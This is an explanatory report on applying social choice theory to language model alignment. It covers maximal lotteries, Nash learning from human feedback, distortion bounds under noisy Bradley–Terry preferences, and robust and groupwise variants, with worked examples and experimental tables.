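A *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority voting in 1785, is an option that beats each other option in more than half of their comparisons. Among the five people who ranked three colours, blue is the Condorcet winner, although red has the highest Borda score. Without green, blue would also win the Borda count, by 3 points to 2. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that a language model should give the answer a majority prefers, and that an irrelevant option like green should not change that answer.

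A Condorcet winner can have a lower average utility than an option it beats. Suppose two users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while a third values A at 0 and B at 0.9. A wins by two votes to one, but its average utility is 0.667 and B's is 0.9. Choosing A over B gives two users 0.1 more utility each and the third 0.9 less.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. Each of the three dice loses to another, so majority comparisons alone don't select any of them.

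### Maximal lotteries

One way to resolve a cycle is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* sets the probabilities so that no option or mixture of options beats the lottery more than half the time.

We can find a maximal lottery by solving a game. Two players each choose a die without seeing the other's choice. Each player's payoff is their die's *margin*, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players have the same dice. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a game has a strategy with an expected margin of at least zero against every opponent. These strategies are the maximal lotteries.

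B beats A by a margin of 1/6, C beats B by 1/6, and A beats C by 7/18. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of playing each die. If all three are in use, none of them can have a positive or negative margin against the mixture, so

- for A: (7/18)c = (1/6)b
- for B: (1/6)a = (1/6)c
- for C: (7/18)a = (1/6)b

The solution is a = 3/13, b = 7/13 and c = 3/13. B gets the largest share, although A has the highest Borda score. A beats C so often that a rival would do well by always rolling A if B, the die that beats A, had a smaller share.

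With more options, a computer can find the lottery quickly by linear programming. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that some researchers use only the winner of each pair and ignore the margin. With that method, each die would get a probability of 1/3.

### Clones and combined electorates

The mathematics is the same when the margins come from voters instead of dice. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries as a voting method in 1965, and the economist Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. Maximal lotteries have three properties that make them attractive for combining preferences.

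If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the earlier example with ten raters, the lottery always selects the short answer, with or without the near-copy that changed the Borda winner.

If we add an exact copy of an option, the copies share that option's probability and the other options' probabilities stay the same. With two copies of C, for example, A would keep 3/13, B would keep 7/13, and the two copies would share the remaining 3/13.

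If the same lottery is maximal for two groups of voters, it is also maximal when they vote together, because the combined margins are an average of the two groups' margins, and an average of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that no method that returns a set of winners without probabilities can both have this property and always elect the Condorcet winner. It also proves that, under a technical restriction on the probabilities, maximal lotteries are the only method that combines this property with resistance to clones and a weak version of the Condorcet property.

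The protection against clones covers only exact copies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026) point out that a near-copy can change the lottery no matter how similar it is to the original. For example, suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer answer P to answer Q, so the lottery always gives P. We then add a lightly edited version of P.

| Number of raters | Ranking |
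|---|---|
| 49 | Edited P, P, Q |
| 49 | Q, edited P, P |
| 2 | P, Q, edited P |

P still beats Q by 51 to 49, but Q beats the edited version of P by 51 to 49, and the edited version beats P by 98 to 2. This is a cycle with margins of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. The maximal lottery now assigns probability 0.96 to Q and 0.02 to each version of P. Adding a near-copy of P has moved almost all the probability to Q, which loses to P.

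### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses for developers to list them all and solve the game directly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed training a policy to approximate the solution, and they named the method NLHF after the paper's title. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with studying this kind of learning first.

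Developers start by training a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first response to the second. They can start with a language model prompted to compare responses, then train it further on human comparisons. The preference model can represent cycles, and with unlimited data, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on which other responses the raters saw. In practice, it will be less accurate for kinds of responses that rarely appeared in the data.

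The training objective comes from a game between two policies, π and π′. Each generates a response, and P(π, π′) is the probability that π's response is preferred. The goal is to find the policy with the highest win probability against its strongest opponent. For a single prompt and a finite list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, so the first policy's payoff is

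P(π, π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. It satisfies

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(W(y, π*)/β) / Z

This is the formula for the optimal win-rate policy against a fixed opponent, except that the opponent is now the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies the solution as a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

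For the dice, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 38% for A, 39% for B and 23% for C. The penalty pulls them towards one third each. This policy is no longer unbeaten, because someone who always rolls B wins 51.3% of the time against it. It does have a weaker guarantee. Since no opponent gets a better payoff than π*,

P(π*, π′) ≥ ½ + β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) − β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

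A rival policy can therefore beat π* more than half the time only if it is further from the reference policy than π* is. A policy that always rolls B is further from the reference policy than π*.

### Finding the equilibrium

Repeatedly retraining the policy to beat its latest version may never converge. With the dice, it would lead from A to B to C and back to A. A classic solution is to train against a mixture of all past versions. The average of the versions then approaches the equilibrium, but storing and running many versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory and compute.

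Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the reference policy. The letters MD stand for mirror descent, a standard optimization method. Each update has two steps, with η as the step size:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ)
2. Make responses that beat the blend more likely: new π(y) ∝ π̃(y) · exp(η · W(y, π̃))

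The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With suitably shrinking steps, the policy after T updates satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1))

The latest policy therefore converges, so developers don't have to average over earlier ones. The bound can be loose in practice. For β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each response separately. Munos and colleagues use an approximate version to train a neural network. The current policy generates one response and a blended opponent generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins, and training makes that response more or less likely based on this estimate minus the KL penalty.

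The reference policy's weight in the blend determines the opponent. At a weight of 0, the policy plays against itself (*self-play*), and at a weight of 1, it plays against the fixed reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this as a trade-off. Self-play may give a more robust policy because the result is less specific to one opponent, but staying closer to the source of the data may also have some benefit. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes another self-play method, SPO, which uses the game's symmetry to train a single policy for both sides.

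Munos and colleagues tested several weights on a summarization task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table shows how often each trained policy won.

| Trained policy | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Blend (weight 0.125) | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Blend (weight 0.75) | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
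| Fixed opponent (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy trained only to beat the starting model had the lowest win rate against it. This could not have happened if training had found the best policy for the judge. The difference may come from the penalty, the optimization, or the gap between the preference model and the judge. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the NLHF methods and did not tune them. They warn that the comparison with RLHF is also unfair, because the two approaches use different learned models. The results show that NLHF can work on a real task, but not that it is better than RLHF.

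### What an unbeaten policy guarantees

The fact that an option is unbeaten does not show how large its gains and losses are. In the report's opening example, the maximal lottery always chooses R, the option with the lowest average.

The limitation comes from using wins as payoffs. If each player received the difference in average utility instead, the equilibrium would choose the option with the highest average. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a related method called Nash averaging, which allows any zero-sum payoffs, including ones based on agents' scores in Atari video games. Developers don't have such scores for most language model responses. However, if people's choices are noisy but more consistent when they care more, win rates carry some information about utilities, which limits how much average utility an unbeaten policy can lose.

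Some researchers also value NLHF for preserving a variety of views. Munos and colleagues imagine three responses and three types of user, each of whom cares about only one comparison:

- Type 1, 32% of users, prefers response 2 to response 1.
- Type 2, 34% of users, prefers response 1 to response 3.
- Type 3, 34% of users, prefers response 3 to response 2.

A reward model gives response 1 a slightly higher score than the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty always chooses it. If type 1 became slightly more common than the other types, RLHF would switch entirely to response 2. The NLHF equilibrium assigns the three responses probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%, which change only slightly when the population changes slightly.

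This variety depends on the cycle rather than the size of the minority. If 51% of users prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium without a penalty never gives the other one. When the equilibrium mixes responses, it doesn't match them to the users who like them, so a type 1 user is no more likely than anyone else to receive response 2.

A further assumption is that people judge a mixture by its separate outcomes, so the chance that a mixture beats an option is the average of its components' chances. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give a counterexample. One self-driving policy is comfortable and another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. A policy that mixes the two equally is acceptable on both criteria, and a majority prefers it to either. Averaging predicts that the mixture loses to the comfortable policy,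 so the equilibrium would never choose it.

Their solution is to ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately. Developers specify acceptable combinations of results, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed. The method then finds the mixture that comes closest to this target against every rival. In a user study of simulated driving, people preferred these mixtures overall to the ones from the ordinary game. The assumption is safer for a chatbot that gives each user a single response, since the user never sees the mixture.

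### How common are cycles?

Without a penalty, NLHF differs from choosing the Condorcet winner only when there isn't one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They prove that, without ties, scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if majority preferences contain no cycles. The equilibrium without a penalty mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, and the mix then includes at least three responses.

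A cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with probability between 0.51 and 0.53. The equilibrium puts all its probability on the fourth response. Even a cycle among inferior responses, however, makes it impossible for scores to reproduce every majority preference.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. In a simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among these rankings produced a cycle. For larger numbers of responses, Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a ranking at random, with more popular responses more likely to rank highly. With at least three raters and bounded differences in popularity, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

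The probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so 100 times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With more raters, the rate approaches 1/n.

These results describe random rankings and don't measure human preferences. Real raters agree about many responses, since almost everyone prefers a coherent answer to a garbled one. The bound on popularity also means that the best response keeps gaining serious competitors as the list grows. This may be realistic when the responses are slight variations on a good answer, but less so when the question has one clearly correct answer.

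Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, repeatedly sampled 64 model responses to the same prompt and used a preference model to compare every pair. In 73.8% of the samples, the response with the highest Borda score was also the Condorcet winner, so the Borda count and the maximal lottery select the same response. The other 26.2% include samples with no Condorcet winner and any in which the Condorcet winner had a lower Borda score than another response. The comparisons came from a preference model, so cycles may be more or less common in people's judgements.

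### Nash and Borda in experiments

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compared NLHF-style methods with standard RLHF in controlled experiments. The models trained with NLHF-style methods followed majority preferences more reliably, handled cycles better and were less sensitive to irrelevant options. The theory predicts these properties, so the experiments mainly confirm that training can achieve them. They don't test whether people are better off with the resulting models.

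Hosseini and colleagues apply the idea without training the policy. Their method, Best-of-Nash, generates several responses, compares each pair with a preference model, and draws the final response from the maximal lottery. With 64 responses, this takes 2,016 comparisons, while ordinary best-of-64 sampling needs only 64 reward scores.

The test of Best-of-Nash used 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Another language model judged each selected response against a reference answer from the dataset. The table compares Best-of-Nash with choosing the response that has the highest Borda score under the same preference model.

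| Dataset | Random response | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Best-of-Nash did slightly better on all three datasets, but with only 100 prompts in each, differences this small could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over a random response came from a good preference model, regardless of the rule used to choose the response.

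In a separate test on HelpSteer2, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same starting model and data. With 128 responses per prompt, selection by reward won 64% of the time and Best-of-Nash won 68%. Best-of-Nash used both a different learned model and a different selection rule, so either could have contributed to the 4-point difference. The small gap between Borda and Nash in the table suggests that the preference model may account for much of it.

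These tests also count wins against fixed reference answers, which favors a policy trained to maximize its win rate against those answers. An equilibrium policy's advantage should appear against rivals that adapt to it, which these tests don't include.

The main theoretical difficulty is that preference models make errors. Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash can fall short of the equilibrium by an amount proportional to the preference model's error times a measure of how unlikely the starting model is to generate some responses. No method that only selects among responses can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For selection by reward, the corresponding bound grows only with the square root of a similar measure. Errors about rare responses can therefore do more damage when a method represents preference cycles.

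### Ranking models with lotteries

Researchers have also proposed maximal lotteries for comparing whole models, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) did for AI agents. The method identifies a top group, the models that get positive probability, instead of ranking every model. It also gives a company no advantage for entering exact copies of its model.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues found in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) that the result can depend heavily on who votes. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each with probability 0.8. Spanish-speaking users agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1, also with probability 0.8.

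If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it all the probability. If the share falls to 49%, the pooled votes form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each. The lottery changes abruptly here, whereas the equilibrium in Munos and colleagues' example changed smoothly with the population. Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 80% of the time, so the lottery serves them badly whenever it chooses only model 1.

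Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximize the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixtures of users. If the range includes each group on its own, the robust lottery in this example chooses model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40% of the time in both groups, whichever model it faces, while always choosing model 1 guarantees only 20%.

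They applied both methods to votes from LMArena, grouping users by the language of their prompts. The standard maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the pooled votes had a clear winner and no cycle at the top. But the language groups often disagreed. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly selected groups had different favourites 42% to 47% of the time.

The most cautious robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it slightly in the best-served groups. They protect groups that a pooled vote would overlook, but they still do not account for how large each group's losses are.

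## How much average utility is lost

A single comparison doesn't show how much better the winner was, but many noisy comparisons can give some information about it. Suppose 51 of 100 users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, while the other 49 prefer B by 10 units. B's total utility is higher by 439 units. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, A would win 51% of comparisons, however much the 49 users cared.

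Now suppose each user follows a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the user's utilities multiplied by a *sensitivity* s. Users sometimes choose the answer they like less, but less often when the utility difference or s is larger. With s = 0.1, the 51 users choose A only 52% of the time, while the 49 choose B 73% of the time. A then wins about 40% of comparisons, so B has the higher win rate. With s = 5, users almost always choose their favourite, and A wins about 51%. A wins the majority of comparisons once s exceeds about 3.9.

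The right answer has the higher win rate at low sensitivity because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. There, each unit of utility changes a user's choice probability by s/4, so the win rate depends on the average difference in utility. For s = 0.1, the straight-line approximation gives A a win rate of 39%, close to the exact figure. If the curve were straight everywhere, the answer with the higher average utility would always have the higher win rate. Halpern and colleagues note that no other curve guarantees this.

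### Distortion

A method's *distortion* measures how much average utility it can lose by relying on comparisons. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure for voting rules in 2006. It is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means that average utility could be as low as a third of the best achievable.

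The classical results assume that voters never make mistakes and that utilities are restricted in some way. Without a restriction, a majority could prefer the winner by an arbitrarily small amount, and the ratio would have no limit. A common restriction is that each voter's utilities add to 1. Even then, the 51 users might value A and B at almost exactly 0.5 each, while the 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. Choosing A gives an average utility of 0.255, compared with 0.745 for B, so the ratio is 2.9.

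The problem gets worse with more options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, summarize the classical bounds for m options:

- If a rule always picks a single winner, its distortion grows at least in proportion to m².
- The Borda count, and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, has infinite distortion.
- If a rule can choose at random, its distortion still grows at least in proportion to √m.

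The square root comes from the following construction. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 10% or less. The voters in that group may value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all 100 options at about 0.01. The group's favourite then has an average utility of about 0.109, while the lottery achieves at most about 0.019, so the ratio is at least about 5.7. The rankings don't reveal which group has the strong preference, because they would be the same if it were any of the other nine.

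### Bracketing the logistic curve

Gölz and colleagues replace the error-free voters with noisy ones. Each user assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1, and these utilities can differ between users in any way. Users compare random pairs of options according to their own Bradley–Terry models, all with the same sensitivity s. The method uses only these choices, but the number of users is unlimited.

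On this scale, the largest possible difference in utility is 1. Dividing the utilities in the opening example by 10 makes them fit the scale, and the example's two sensitivities become 1 and 50.

The main lemma traps the logistic curve between straight lines. As the utility difference rises from 0 to 1, the probability of choosing the better option starts at ½ and climbs ever more slowly. It therefore stays below the tangent at 0 and above the chord that joins its two ends. These lines have slopes

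T = s/4 and C = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) − ½

T is the larger of the two. The lemma states that for any user and any options x and y,

P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ T·u(x) − C·u(y)

If the user likes x at least as much as y, the tangent bounds the left side above by T·u(x) − T·u(y). If the user prefers y, the chord bounds it above by C·u(x) − C·u(y). Since C is smaller than T and utilities are never negative, changing the second T to C in the first bound, or the first C to T in the second, cannot lower the bound. The left side is therefore at most T·u(x) − C·u(y) in both cases.

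The right side of the lemma is linear in the user's utilities, so the inequality survives averaging over users. With U for average utility,

W(x, y) − ½ ≤ T·U(x) − C·U(y)

The same holds if x and y are policies that choose among options at random. This connects win rates to average utilities without requiring knowledge of any individual's utilities.

### A limit for every method

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

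T/C = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

when there are many options. Unlimited data doesn't help, because very different options can have identical win rates.

Suppose the sensitivity is 5, and 2.47% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 97.53% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority chooses the other answer only 51.2% of the time. The special answer therefore wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another.

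Every comparison now looks evenly split, so a method can only guess which answer is special. With many answers, it will almost always guess wrong. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.0098 for each of the others.

If each user made several comparisons, a method could look for the few people who keep choosing the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of user is. But the limit still applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to each of the others more than half the time. In the example, a tiny increase in the majority's utility for the other answers makes the special answer a Condorcet loser. Borda and maximal lotteries both give Condorcet losers a probability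 of at most 1/m, so asking each user more questions doesn't improve their worst case.

### Why NLHF attains the limit

Let π be the NLHF policy, which no permitted rival beats more than half the time, and let π* be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since π* is one of the rivals, W(π, π*) is at least ½. The lemma then gives

0 ≤ W(π, π*) − ½ ≤ T·U(π) − C·U(π*)

Rearranging, U(π*)/U(π) ≤ T/C, which is the limit that no method can improve on.

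NLHF has the best possible guarantee because it maximizes the policy's lowest win probability against any permitted rival, and π*, the permitted policy with the highest average utility, is always one of those rivals. The proof doesn't require finding π* or measuring anyone's utility. The result holds for any way of sampling pairs and any limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. If developers use a KL penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee covers only rivals no further from the reference than the trained policy is.

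The next table gives the bound at three sensitivities, along with the range that contains the Borda count's distortion at each. Borda's exact distortion is unknown.

| Sensitivity | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.0 to 25 |

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes then give less information about how much they care. As s grows, the bound approaches s/2, so it becomes infinite for people who never make mistakes. But unlike the classical bounds, it doesn't grow with the number of options. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if someone would choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

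NLHF can still lose a large share of the average utility. In the opening example, suppose each user assigns utility 0 to the answer they like less. With the rescaled sensitivity of 50, A wins slightly more than half of comparisons, so NLHF without a KL limit always chooses it. A's average utility is 0.051 and B's is 0.49, a ratio of 9.6, which is well within the bound of 25.

### Why Borda can lose more

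Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO both choose the option with the highest Borda score, so Borda's bounds apply to them too.

The upper bound for Borda is (T/C)². The proof compares the winner with the best option only through the field, so it has to use the lemma twice, and each use can lose a factor of T/C. First, the Borda winner beats the field at least half the time on average, so the field's average utility is at most T/C times the winner's. Second, the option with the highest average utility has a Borda score no higher than the winner's, which limits how far its average utility can exceed the field's.

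The composition of the field can therefore substantially reduce average utility. This example uses a sensitivity of 10 and follows the construction behind Gölz and colleagues' lower bound.

| Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.3% | 1 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Average | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

X beats Y 50.04% of the time, and Z beats Y 50.27% of the time. If 98% of the sampled answers are Y, Z has the highest Borda score because of its slightly larger margin over Y. Yet X has about seven times Z's average utility and beats Z in 52% of comparisons. X is the Condorcet winner, so NLHF would choose it.

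Gölz and colleagues point out that the same problem could affect chatbot leaderboards that fit one Bradley–Terry score to each model. In the worst case, the top model could be far less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. They also prove that the loss from Bradley–Terry scoring can be unbounded at any sensitivity if the two items in a pair are not drawn independently. This could matter for Arena, which gives new and highly ranked models extra comparisons.

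### How a KL limit can make the loss exponential

Without a KL limit, RLHF only has to rank the best response first. A KL limit may prevent the model from always giving that response, so the order of the other responses also matters. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with the sensitivity.

The example has three kinds of answer. Almost everyone loves the popular answer and finds the fallback answer slightly useful, while a tiny minority wants only the niche answer. The numbers below are for a sensitivity of 10.

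| Answer | Utility for 0.045% of users | Utility for everyone else | Average utility | Win rate against the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | – |
| Fallback | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.035% |
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.050% |

The fallback and niche answers both lose to the popular answer almost every time. The niche answer loses slightly less often because its few supporters reliably choose it. If nearly all the sampled answers are popular ones, these comparisons determine the fitted rewards, and the niche answer gets a higher reward than the fallback. This requires the niche and fallback answers to each make up less than about one in 3,100 sampled answers. When people compare these two answers directly, 73% choose the fallback, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

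This ranking does harm only when RLHF can't give the popular answer often. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives that answer and splits the rest of its probability equally between the niche answer and the fallback. A KL limit of log 2, about 0.69, lets RLHF move all the probability to either of these two, but not make the popular answer common. RLHF therefore moves almost all the probability to the niche answer, although the fallback's average utility is about 220 times as high. In the same construction, the ratio is about 3 at a sensitivity of 5 and about 22,000 at 15.

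NLHF avoids this mistake because it directly uses the win rate between the fallback and the niche answer. A policy that always gives the niche answer cannot be an equilibrium, because it would lose to the permitted policy that always gives the fallback.

The example depends on sampling comparisons from a distribution very different from the reference policy's. If the reference policy had generated the compared answers, most pairs would have contained only fallback and niche answers, and the fallback would have received the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do in that case, knowing only that it can do as badly as the lower end of Borda's range.

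Oko, Ulichney and colleagues revisit the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by analyzing RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits extreme reward scores. They focus on the mismatch between the training data and the model's own outputs, and their subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential loss is therefore better understood as a warning about that mismatch than as an estimate of how much utility RLHF usually loses.

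### Guarantees for groups

A good average for the whole population can hide a large loss for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF bound to possibly overlapping groups that developers specify in advance, such as older users and users with children. The method trains one policy whose responses depend on the user's groups. With enough data, the bound of T/C holds for every group at once, measured against the best fixed policy for that group.

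A user may belong to several groups but can receive only one response. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each, since 20 groups have more than a million possible combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one candidate policy per group and mix the policies of the groups a user belongs to. The number of comparisons they need grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

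The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. If they all share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Comparisons then don't need to reveal how strongly anyone feels, because no one has to compromise.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on a survey in which people rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. They measured the ratio for whichever of six overlapping groups fared worst.

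| Method | No mistakes | Sensitivity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| A coffee chosen at random | 1.12 | – |

NLHF raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group would have done better with a random coffee. The losses were much smaller than the theory allows. The bound is 2.07 at a sensitivity of 4, and there is no bound for people who make no mistakes. However, a KL limit kept every policy in the experiment fairly close to a random choice of coffee, which left less room for large ratios than the theory does.

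### When mistakes reveal little

These bounds depend on people making more mistakes when they care less. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can rely on this. Mistakes may have other causes, and even if they do reflect strength of preference, developers must know the exact relationship to interpret them.

Under some plausible relationships between utility and choice, win probabilities also don't show how large the differences in utility are. Suppose the chance of choosing x over y is u(x)/(u(x) + u(y)). Someone then has a 91% chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.1, and the same chance of choosing an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0.01, although the difference in utility is ten times larger in the first case. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but its scores are the logarithms of the utilities. Gölz and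 colleagues' bound doesn't cover it because they assume that the scores are proportional to the utilities.

### One user and many prompts

Losses of this kind can occur even when people don't disagree. Zhao and colleagues consider a single standard of quality and treat prompts as the voters. The candidates are strategies for answering that a language model learned before training on comparisons. This training only changes which strategy the model uses for each prompt.

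Comparisons would be enough if the model could recognize the best strategy for every prompt, because they show which strategy wins on each one. But a model with limited capacity has to treat many different prompts alike. The next table adds numbers to an example from Zhao and colleagues in which the model cannot tell three prompts apart.

| Prompt | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
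| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Strategy C has by far the highest average utility, though it is not the best on any prompt. RLHF would choose A, which has the highest Borda score, with 4 points against 3 for C and 2 for B. NLHF would also choose A, because A beats each of the others on two of the three prompts.

One partial remedy is to ask raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. If a win required a difference of more than 0.5, C would tie with A on the first two prompts and beat it on the third. C would also beat B on the first two prompts and tie on the third, so it would become the Condorcet winner. Zhao and colleagues caution that this works only where such a coarse standard is good enough. They consider it more promising to collect a small amount of data on how good the answers are.

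Zhao and colleagues then prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can avoid the problem in general. For any such method and any model, there are utilities for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons and utilities that add up to 1 on each prompt, as long as prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the categories into which the model can sort prompts.

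The proof builds on the example with ten groups of voters, replacing the voters with prompts. Unlike in that example, a model can learn to sort prompts into categories and use a different strategy for each, much as a country can elect a different candidate in each district. Zhao and colleagues show that the prompts can be divided into groups so that every group is spread roughly evenly across the categories, whichever sorting the model learns. Within each category, the model must then rarely use the strategy that works best for some group, and that may be the group for which the choice matters most. If mistakes depend on the ratio of utilities, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

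The theorem shows that every model has bad cases, but not that they are common. The groups of prompts it uses have no pattern that the model can learn, whereas in practice similar prompts often call for similar strategies.

### Do raters penalize backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues argue that *backtracking*, in which a model questions and revises earlier steps of its reasoning, is a real compromise strategy. It makes answers to easy problems longer without improving them, but on a hard problem it can prevent a wrong answer. When they examined the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on ten problems, the great majority of its backtracking corrected no error. This fits their view that models use backtracking as a general precaution because they cannot predict when they will need it.

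To test how raters respond, they took 50 problems from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and generated ten answers per problem with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They kept only the correct answers and paired one that backtracked with one that did not. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, stood in for the human rater. It received either standard instructions for RLHF raters or a short request to choose the better response. The table shows how often it preferred the answer without backtracking.

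| Pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct answer, longest backtracking answer | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct answer, longest backtracking answer | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Short | 70% | 78% |

The simulated rater preferred the direct answer in every condition, even when the test used the shortest answer of each kind. But the samples were small, because many problems didn't produce a suitable pair. The percentages are consistent with 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH. If those counts are right, the 52% represents 14 choices for the direct answer and 11 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human raters may also judge differently from a language model.

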